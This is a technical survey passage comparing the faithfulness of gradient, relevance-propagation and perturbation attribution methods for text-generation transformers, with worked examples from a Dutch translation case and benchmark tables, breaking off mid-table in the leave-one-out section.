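# Faithfulness of attribution methods for text generation models: gradient, perturbation and context-mixing approaches compared

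## What attribution scores for generated text are, and what makes them faithful

Input attribution techniques estimate how much each part of a language model's input mattered to the text it produced. Each part, usually a token (a word or fragment of a word), receives a number called its attribution score. Researchers often display the scores as a heat map, with high-scoring words shaded darker. The techniques are post-hoc, meaning researchers apply them to a finished model without retraining it.

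Attribution scores are used to investigate practical questions, such as whether an invented fact in a summary came from the source document or from words the model had already written, and which part of a prompt set off a harmful answer. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists both among the problems that depend on attribution. Input attribution traces an output back to the text in the model's context, while neighbouring techniques trace it to training examples or to components inside the network.

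Attribution scores are easy to produce, but it is hard to know whether to believe them. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, reports a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Those were classification tasks, and methods can disagree in additional ways when the output is generated text.

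### One token at a time

A language model writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to its input, and predicting again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one, for example the most probable. The tokens already written are called the generated prefix. As Nguyen stresses, every generated token is an output at one step and an input at every later step.

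A classifier that labels a film review "positive" makes one prediction, so an attribution method returns one list of scores, with one entry per input token. A generation model makes $n$ predictions to produce an answer of $n$ tokens, and each prediction needs its own list. Each list is one entry longer than the last because it also covers the output token just generated. Together, the lists form a table of the effect of every input token and every earlier output token on each output token. For a prompt of $m$ tokens, the table has $mn + n(n-1)/2$ scores. A 100-token summary of a 500-token document has 54,950 scores, compared with 500 for a classifier that sorts the same document by topic.

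*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) includes a small table of this kind. It shows gradient-based scores for M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, translating the English sentence "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as *De leraar verliest zijn baan* ("the (male) teacher loses his job").

| Output token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De (prefix) | leraar (prefix) | verliest (prefix) | zijn (prefix) |
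|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Each row gives the attribution scores for one output token. The model got the gender wrong at *zijn* ("his"). For that token, the English word "teacher" scores only 0.03, while the masculine noun *leraar*, which the model had already generated, scores 0.13. Sarti and colleagues take this as a hint that a general tendency towards masculine forms caused the mistake. When they replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, the probability of the correct pronoun *haar* rose by 0.20, so the noun in the prefix seems to influence the pronoun.

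The highest score in that row, though, belongs to "her", the one word that should have prevented the error. All the scores are positive, so 0.21 could mean that "her" pushed the model towards *zijn* or away from it. (Presumably it did some of both, because it calls for a possessive pronoun, but a feminine one.) The ambiguity arises partly because a gradient method scores every coordinate of the vector that represents a token, and the software has to merge these scores into a single number. If it does this by taking the length of the vector of scores, the sign is lost.

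### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current text generators are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector and update those vectors through a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic of one layer in full. The families of attribution methods use different parts of that arithmetic.

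A layer starts with attention, the only step in which information moves between positions. It takes place in parallel units called attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $i$, the head compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ that is visible from $i$, and turns the results into attention weights:

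$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. If the scaled comparisons for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then computes the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix.

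The layer adds the results of all its attention heads to the vector already at position $i$, which is called the residual connection. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the existing vector. Normalisation steps, usually placed before each block, keep the vectors at a manageable scale.

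After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the blocks' outputs are added together, a logit is (normalisation aside) a sum of contributions from the heads, the feed-forward blocks and the last token's original vector. It is not a sum of separate contributions from the input tokens, for two reasons. First, after the first layer, the vector at the position of "teacher" contains information from the other words, and every further layer mixes in more, a process called context mixing. Second, a token both supplies content through its value vector and, through its key and query, helps set the attention weights that determine how much content flows from itself and from other tokens.

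M2M-100 is an encoder-decoder model, the classic design for machine translation. An encoder first processes the whole source sentence, and every token can attend to every other. A decoder then writes the translation, attending to its own earlier output (the prefix) and, through a separate set of heads, to the encoder's vectors. This keeps source and prefix separate, so the table above divides into two blocks. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT and Llama families, now dominate text generation. They place prompt and answer in one sequence, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The same attention heads handle the user's question and the model's own partial answer, so the analyst has to separate the two.

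A third design, the encoder-only model, is used mostly for classification. BERT is the best-known example. Researchers tested attribution methods first and most thoroughly on these models, but the results may not carry over to decoder-only generators because, as Zhao and Shan (2024) point out in *ReAGent*, the attention mechanisms and tasks are different.

In any architecture, a row of scores explains a single number, called the target. The target might be the logit of *zijn*, its log probability, or its margin over *haar*. The analyst has to choose the target and decide whether the generated prefix can receive scores.

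### Faithful and plausible

Most of this literature takes its terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful, which the paper illustrates with an invented system that draws a heat map over the input text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers.

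The example also shows why testing whether explanations help people doesn't establish that they are faithful, since they may help for the wrong reason. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings like a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse there than none.

The translation table is a milder case of the same temptation. Its highest scores pair "teacher" with *leraar* (0.20), "loses" with *verliest* (0.25), "her" with *zijn* (0.21) and "job" with *baan* (0.24), much as a bilingual dictionary would. These pairings look right to anyone who knows both languages. That is evidence about how translators work, but the pairings would look just as right if the model had worked in some other way.

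### Why there is rarely an answer key

Attribution scores for an ordinary output can't be checked against the correct scores, because nobody has them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't supply them by judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Annotators can mark the words they think are important, but their marks only show what a person would rely on. The model may have reached the same answer from other cues, or reached a wrong answer, which needs explaining just as much.

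Every weight and multiplication in an open model can be inspected, but there is no agreed rule for reducing them to one number per token. Heat maps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify in the literature but do not endorse. This assumption often fails in language. In a review that calls a film "not bad", neither word is favourable alone, and how much credit each deserves for a "positive" label is a matter of convention. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct.

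That conclusion is right as far as it goes, but it shouldn't let the methods off too lightly. "How much did this sentence matter?" has no single answer. "How far does the probability of this answer fall if the sentence is blanked out?" does have one, and scores can predict it well or badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this thought into a formal definition. An attribution is faithful relative to a given model, a given family of interventions and a given tolerance, and it must meet two conditions:

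- The scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- The interventions are ones that the model's training prepared it for, for example because it saw text with masked words.

The second condition matters because text with words removed is out-of-distribution for most models, and a model's reaction to it may reveal little about how the model handles normal text. The paper faults gradient methods under the first condition and perturbation methods under the second. The standard is demanding, and it favors researchers who train their own model to meet it. It also rules out masking as a test for any model that wasn't trained on masked text.

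Most researchers use looser tests. They delete the high-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes, or they construct cases where they partly know which tokens matter. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training, such as one that places the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", the passage must have influenced the answer. The high scores should therefore fall on the passage, though the test doesn't establish how large each score should be.

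Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against classifying methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is much simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or even a particular input. A method might do well on film reviews and poorly on question answering.

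### The families, and a shared toolkit

Four families of methods compete to fill in the table.

- **Gradient methods** measure how strongly the target responds to a tiny change in each token's vector, and their relatives in relevance propagation pass the target's value back through the network, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant.
- **Perturbation methods** delete, mask or replace a piece of the input, run the model again, and take the change in the target as the score.
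- **Attention-based methods** use the attention weights themselves as scores.
- **Value-based measures of context mixing** also take into account the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so as to estimate how much each token actually passed on.

Researchers often use Inseq to run several of these methods on one model. Sarti and colleagues built this open-source Python library because existing tools were mainly for classifiers. It works with both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models and lets the user choose the target. The 2023 release covered gradients, perturbation and raw attention weights. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists later additions, including value zeroing, which blanks out a token's value vectors and measures the effect on the other tokens. Three lines of code can produce a table like the Dutch one. Sarti and colleagues note that the library has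 no built-in measure of faithfulness or plausibility, and they advise against using its output in high-risk settings.

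## Gradients and relevance propagation

A transformer's operations are differentiable, so backpropagation can both train it and score its inputs. The software runs the model forward on a text, then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, starting from the target (such as the logit of *zijn*). One backward pass gives the derivative of the target with respect to every coordinate of every token's vector, in both the prompt and the generated prefix.

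Attribution scores based on these derivatives account for the whole network, including the feed-forward blocks and the computation of the attention weights. The model reads the original text with nothing removed, so the scores don't depend on how it handles incomplete sentences. Gradients also take less computation than removing tokens. For a 100-token summary of a 500-token document, removing one token at a time takes 54,950 extra runs of the model, one per score. Gradients take 100 backward passes, one per output token.

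Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out that the same backward pass can score every neuron, whereas a perturbation method would have to repeat its experiments at each layer. The backward pass requires extra memory to hold the intermediate values of the forward pass.

### Gradient norm and gradient×input

The simplest methods differ only in how they turn a token's gradient, which is a long vector, into one score. Write $f$ for the target and $x_t$ for the vector of token $t$. The gradient norm measures the size of the gradient. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use two versions, the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares:

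$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert_2^2$$

A norm discards the sign. Gradient×input keeps it by taking the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t$$

Gradient×input is exact for a linear function. For example, $f = 3a - 2b$ has gradient $(3, -2)$, so at $a = 1$, $b = 2$ the scores are 3 and −4. They add up to $f = -1$, and each equals the amount $f$ loses when that input is set to zero. For a nonlinear function, gradient×input only estimates this loss, because it assumes that the slope at the current point stays constant all the way to zero.

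As Arras and colleagues note, gradients explain the derivative of the logit, not the logit itself. They identify the tokens whose slight alteration would change the prediction most. This is an odd thing to measure in text because words are discrete, so a slightly altered vector for "teacher" doesn't correspond to any word.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope at one point can also be misleading when a function saturates. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient×input are both 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. A model's output probabilities also saturate as they approach 1, which is one reason to explain logits instead.

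Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "no information" and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

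Here $i$ indexes single coordinates, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its vector's coordinates. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path consists of the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 while $2\alpha < 1$, which is the first half of the path, and 0 afterwards. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives a score of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$.

This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

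$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. If the logit of *zijn* is 5 points above its baseline value and "her" scores −1, the −1 is a contribution, in logit points, to that 5-point difference. Gradient norms have no such unit. Completeness also helps check the software's approximation of the integral, which uses a finite number of steps. If the scores don't add up to the difference from the baseline, there were too few steps.

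Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. This holds because the formula uses only the function and its derivatives.

### Noise, baselines and cost

The standard complaint about plain gradients is that they are noisy. In a deep network the gradient can change erratically between neighbouring inputs, so its value at one point may be a poor guide to the region around it. Achtibat and colleagues use this effect to explain why gradient×input barely beat random scores in their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter language model.

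The usual response is to average gradients, either along a path (integrated gradients) or over copies of the input with random noise added (SmoothGrad). Achtibat and colleagues call both methods unsuccessful on large transformers, though their results for integrated gradients are mixed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients did far better than gradient×input, while SmoothGrad did worse than random scores at next-word prediction. On question answering with the encoder-decoder model Flan-T5, the top integrated-gradients score fell inside the answer passage only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for gradient×input.

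Choosing a baseline is a harder problem. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average input, samples from the training data, and a paraphrase of the sentence. The choice can determine the result. In the saturation example, baselines of −1, 0 and 1 give scores of 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly for this reason. In ordinary use, there are no known correct attributions to tune the baseline against.

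A defender can answer that every claim about how much something mattered involves a comparison, and that integrated gradients at least make the comparison explicit. An analyst who wants to know why the model wrote *zijn* could use the vector of *leerkracht* as the baseline for *leraar* and keep all other tokens fixed. The scores for *leraar* would then sum to the effect of that swap. I think this is a good defense of the endpoints, but the path between them still passes through mixtures of the two word vectors that did not occur in training. So the claim that this family of methods leaves the text unchanged is true of plain gradients but not of integrated gradients.

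The last objection to integrated gradients is the compute it needs, since every step along the path takes its own forward and backward pass. At 20 steps per output token, the 100-token summary needs 2,000 forward and backward passes. That is 20 times as many as a plain gradient needs, but still far fewer than the 54,950 runs needed to remove tokens one by one. The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the length of the document, so the advantage over token removal increases on long inputs. On a ten-word prompt, token removal needs fewer runs.

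### Relevance propagation, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, handles saturation without integrating gradients along a path. It starts with the whole target logit at the last layer and passes it back through the network. Each layer distributes the amount it has received, called relevance, among its inputs. The relevance that reaches the token vectors gives the attribution scores.

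In a linear layer, neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $w_{ij}$ are weights and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. LRP shares out the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed to that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron, giving it a value of 4, and the neuron has received a relevance of 8. The first input gets $6/4 \times 8 = 12$ and the second gets $-2/4 \times 8 = -4$, so the total is still 8.

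The small number $\epsilon$ reduces the very large relevance scores that arise when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 6 and −5.9, the neuron's value would be 0.1, and without $\epsilon$ the two inputs would receive 60 and −59 times its relevance.

If every layer keeps the total relevance constant, the token scores add up to the logit. This property is called conservation, and it is the relevance-propagation version of completeness. In practice the biases receive some of the relevance, because they also contributed to the sums. Arras and colleagues suggest checking the software by setting all biases to zero, since the scores should then add up to the logit exactly.

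Each activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance goes to the input. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, this rule gives the input a score of 1 even though the slope is 0.

Normalisation divides a vector by its own standard deviation (or a similar measure of size), so scaling the whole vector barely changes the result. A linear approximation at the current point therefore leaves almost no total relevance to distribute among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues report a calculation by Ali and colleagues (2022) in which the approximation's constant term accounts for over 99% of the relevance at typical settings. Ali and colleagues solved this by treating the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear, so the linear rule applies. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a linear approximation around zero.

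### Two ways through attention

LRP variants for transformers differ in how they handle attention. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both factors depend on the input tokens, so each variant needs a rule for dividing the product's relevance between them.

CP-LRP (conservative propagation) assigns all of an attention head's relevance to the value vectors and none to the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. Ali and colleagues treat these weights as constants, so the head's output is a weighted sum of the values, and relevance flows back to each position in proportion to its contribution to that sum.

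AttnLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation by Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, each factor gets a relevance of 1. This equal split is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The product is zero until both factors are present, so the factor added last gets all the credit, and each factor is last in one of the two possible orders.

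The half that went to the attention weights then has to travel back through the softmax. Let $c_i$ be the scaled comparison of query and key for position $i$, $a_i$ the resulting attention weight, and $R_{a_i}$ the relevance that the weight received. AttnLRP assigns

$$R_{c_i} = c_i\Bigl(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Bigr)$$

and finally divides each $R_{c_i}$ equally between the query and the key.

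The softmax step does not conserve relevance. For example, comparisons of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If those weights receive relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule returns −0.130, 0.055 and 0, so a total relevance of 1 becomes −0.075. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by arguing that softmax has a built-in bias, since it outputs equal weights even when all inputs are zero, and that the missing relevance belongs to this bias. Even if one accepts this, the token scores no longer add up to the logit. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally. This is true of the equal split, but it holds for the softmax step only if the bias counts as a recipient of relevance.

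You et al. raise a sharper objection to the equal split. A network can compute $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ or as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$. The result is the same, but if credit is split in half at each multiplication, the three numbers' scores depend on the grouping. The table also includes gradient×input and integrated gradients for comparison.

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
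|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient×input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance. Earlier work had found the same fault in LRP for other types of layer. You et al. also trained small attention networks without a softmax on images of handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the multiplications can be done in either order, but the two orders produced scores that were not fully correlated.

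How much this matters depends on what faithfulness is supposed to mean. If an explanation should reflect how the model arrived at its output, then perhaps two networks that compute their outputs differently should get different explanations. That argument has some force when the networks differ in substance, but little when they differ only in the placement of brackets. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so one model can't get two different AttnLRP results this way. The example shows that the equal split is partly a convention, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores are bad.

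Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights should receive any credit. You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out scores better than AttnLRP did on BERT classifiers.

### Why relevance propagation is a modified gradient×input

None of these rules needs special software for every layer, because ordinary backpropagation already performs most of the computation. Arras and colleagues prove this for each rule, building on tricks others had used.

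Start with a linear layer, and suppose that the relevance of each output neuron equals its value times its gradient, $R_j = z_j \cdot \partial f/\partial z_j$. By the chain rule, the gradient at input $i$ is $\sum_j w_{ij}\, \partial f/\partial z_j$. Multiply by $z_i$ and substitute $R_j / z_j$ for the gradient at $j$:

$$z_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

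This is the LRP rule for linear layers with $\epsilon = 0$. Gradient×input and LRP are identical in this case, and only the nonlinear steps need changing.

The change freezes part of a computation. Deep-learning libraries let a programmer mark a number as a constant, so the forward pass still uses it but the backward pass treats its derivative as zero. This changes the model's gradients without changing its output.

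| Step | What the programmer freezes | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | nothing | already follows the linear rule |
| Activation function $g(z)$ | the ratio $g(z)/z$ | passes through unchanged |
| Normalisation | the standard deviation | follows the linear rule |
| Weights times values, CP-LRP | the attention weights | all goes to the values |
| Weights times values, AttnLRP | half of the product | half goes to each factor |
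| Softmax, AttnLRP | nothing | follows the rule given above |

The ordinary gradient×input of $a \times b$ gives $ab$ to each factor, which counts the product twice and is why the scores in the previous table came to 72. For AttnLRP's product, writing $ab$ as $\tfrac12 ab$ plus a frozen $\tfrac12 ab$ halves both gradients, so each factor gets $\tfrac12 ab$.

After these edits, multiplying the gradient from one normal backward pass by the input gives the LRP scores. The calculation has no denominator, so it does not need $\epsilon$. Arras and colleagues found this version of AttnLRP to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original toolbox, depending on the model and hardware. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same method to forecasting transformers.

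For the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the ratio $g(z)/z$ is the same as the slope. Freezing the ratio therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, and so, as Sarpong and Commey mention, LRP and gradient×input coincide on ReLU networks without biases. The differences in transformers come from smoother activation functions, normalisation and attention. An LRP score is the gradient×input of a partly frozen copy of the model, which gives the same output on this input but would react differently to another. The main question about LRP is whether this copy fairly represents the original model. A plain gradient is computed on the original model, but it explains the slope of the output when users usually want an explanation of the output itself.

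### The original evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a decoder-only model that is now several generations old. They replaced input tokens step by step with a neutral value, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest-scoring, and tracked the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the scores are good, confidence should drop sharply when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced first and stay high when the lowest-scoring ones are, so they used the area between the two curves as their measure. They ran the test on film-review classification (IMDB) and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, which is closer to text generation.

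| Method | IMDB (classification) | Wikipedia (next word) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first on both tasks, with a substantial lead over CP-LRP and a much larger one over plain gradients. On Wikipedia, the runner-up was a much cruder method that combines attention weights with gradients and ignores most of the network. It came within about 10% of the best score, which suggests that following relevance carefully through every component isn't essential. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that replacing tokens can create out-of-distribution inputs and that results depend on the replacement value. They also designed AttnLRP and chose the test themselves,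 which is normal for a new method but is a reason to wait for others to evaluate it.

Achtibat and colleagues' second comparison, on question answering, used Flan-T5 and the larger Mixtral model. For 96% of the questions Mixtral answered correctly, the token with the highest AttnLRP score was inside the passage that annotators had marked as containing the answer, against 50% for CP-LRP. This tests plausibility, since it assumes that the model used only the marked words, which they admit is not quite accurate.

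In a small demonstration, Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP traced the prediction to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The intervention confirms that the neurons affect the model's output, though the prompts were hand-picked.

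Later comparisons have been less one-sided. In a test based on subject-verb agreement, Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on Llama 3 models but worse on GPT-2. They could not explain the difference.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Researchers often choose methods in this family for their formal properties, especially completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties guarantee nothing for one common purpose.

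The purpose is to learn how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether its output would rise if a feature increased slightly, or whether the output depends on that feature at all. The user knows the attribution score and must decide between two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualify. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features, using Shapley values. There are two assumptions:

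- The baseline lies, at least partly, outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and straight-line pieces outside it.

Zero baselines normally meet the first condition, and Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet the second.

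Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can beat guessing. Let sensitivity be the probability that the user detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the probability that the user correctly reports its absence, each taken for the worst model in the class. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

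The idea of the proof fits into one dimension. Compare three functions at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| $\min(2x,\, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Near $x = 2$, the first function is flat, the second rises and the third falls. Completeness gives all three the same score because it requires the score to equal the difference between the function's values at the two endpoints. The general proof keeps the function's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away to produce any desired score. Increasing a feature with a positive score therefore may not increase the output, and a feature with a zero score may still be relevant.

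Plain gradients tell the three functions apart at once, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes the gradient always determines whether the output reacts to a feature. Integrated gradients also depend on the function's behaviour further from the input. This is why they gave a score of 1 where the slope was 0, but it also makes them unreliable about what happens nearby. Neither method is at fault, because the slope and the total gain are different facts about a function.

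A worst-case result doesn't rule out methods doing well on the models people actually train, and Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this possibility in two ways. They showed that for a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, a complete and linear method gets the direction of the effect wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images all the methods performed close to chance.

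None of those networks was a language model, and the purpose is hard to apply to text because the theorem describes what happens when a feature changes slightly, which a word can't do. Someone studying a summary is more likely to want to know what would happen if a sentence were removed, which moves the input back towards a baseline. Completeness covers that kind of change only for the input as a whole. If $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients from zero give each input ½, while setting either one to zero lowers $f$ by 1.

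LRP falls outside the theorem as stated because it conserves the output itself, not a difference from a baseline. But any method that conserves the output exactly must also give a score of 1 to all three functions in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that satisfying completeness and linearity is not enough to answer the user's question about local behaviour. Some summaries overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties.

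They advise stating that question precisely and then testing the model directly by running it many times on altered inputs. For a question about ten features of an image, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a reliable answer in the worst case, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A narrow question can require far fewer runs. To learn how *leraar* affected the Dutch pronoun, Sarti and colleagues replaced the word and ran the translation model once more.

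## Removing or changing parts of the input

Perturbation methods routinely run experiments like Sarti and colleagues' swap of *leraar* for *leerkracht*. The case for these methods is strong. If two prompts differ in exactly one sentence, and the probability of an answer is 0.9 with the sentence and 0.2 without it, then the sentence made the difference. That conclusion doesn't depend on a rule for sending credit back through a softmax, or on a gradient that might change a short distance away. The scores are also easy to check because, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite*, removing a part of the context that led to a response should change that response substantially.

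Perturbation methods don't need the model's weights. Anyone who can send text to a model and read its output probabilities can compute the scores, and some versions need only the text of the reply. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests using these methods for auditing. An outside party can choose the altered inputs and run the tests, which gives a developer less opportunity to steer the explanation away from bad behaviour. Because the scores depend only on inputs and outputs, they also satisfy implementation invariance, which AttnLRP violates.

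Removal also differs from asking a model to cite its sources. A citation points to text that supports a statement, so a model that misreads a document may have nothing to cite. A perturbation method can still find the misread sentence, because removing it would change the answer.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest perturbation method removes one piece at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it for a whole response. Let $C$ be the context, split into sources $s_1, \dots, s_d$ (usually sentences or paragraphs), $Q$ the user's question and $R$ the response. The leave-one-out score of source $i$ is

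$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

The software feeds the model the shortened context followed by the original response and records the probability of each response token, without generating a new response. If the log probability of a summary is −20 with the full article and −26 without the article's third sentence, that sentence scores 6, meaning that removing it makes the summary about 400 times less probable.

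Removing each source in turn takes one run per source plus one run on the full context. An article of 20 sentences takes 21 runs, however long the summary is, because a transformer can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a given response in a single pass. For the same reason, token-by-token removal doesn't need a separate run for each score. One run gives a deletion's effect on every later output token, so a 100-token summary of a 500-token document takes 599 runs rather than 54,950. This takes less computation than integrated gradients but more than plain gradients.

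### Redundant sentences and Shapley values

Leave-one-out has a well-known limitation. Suppose a context contains two relevant sentences, A and B, and the target is 1 when the model gives its answer and 0 when it doesn't. A and B might state the same fact, so that either is enough, or each might supply half of the reasoning, so that the model needs both.

| | Either sentence suffices | Both sentences are needed |
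|---|---|---|
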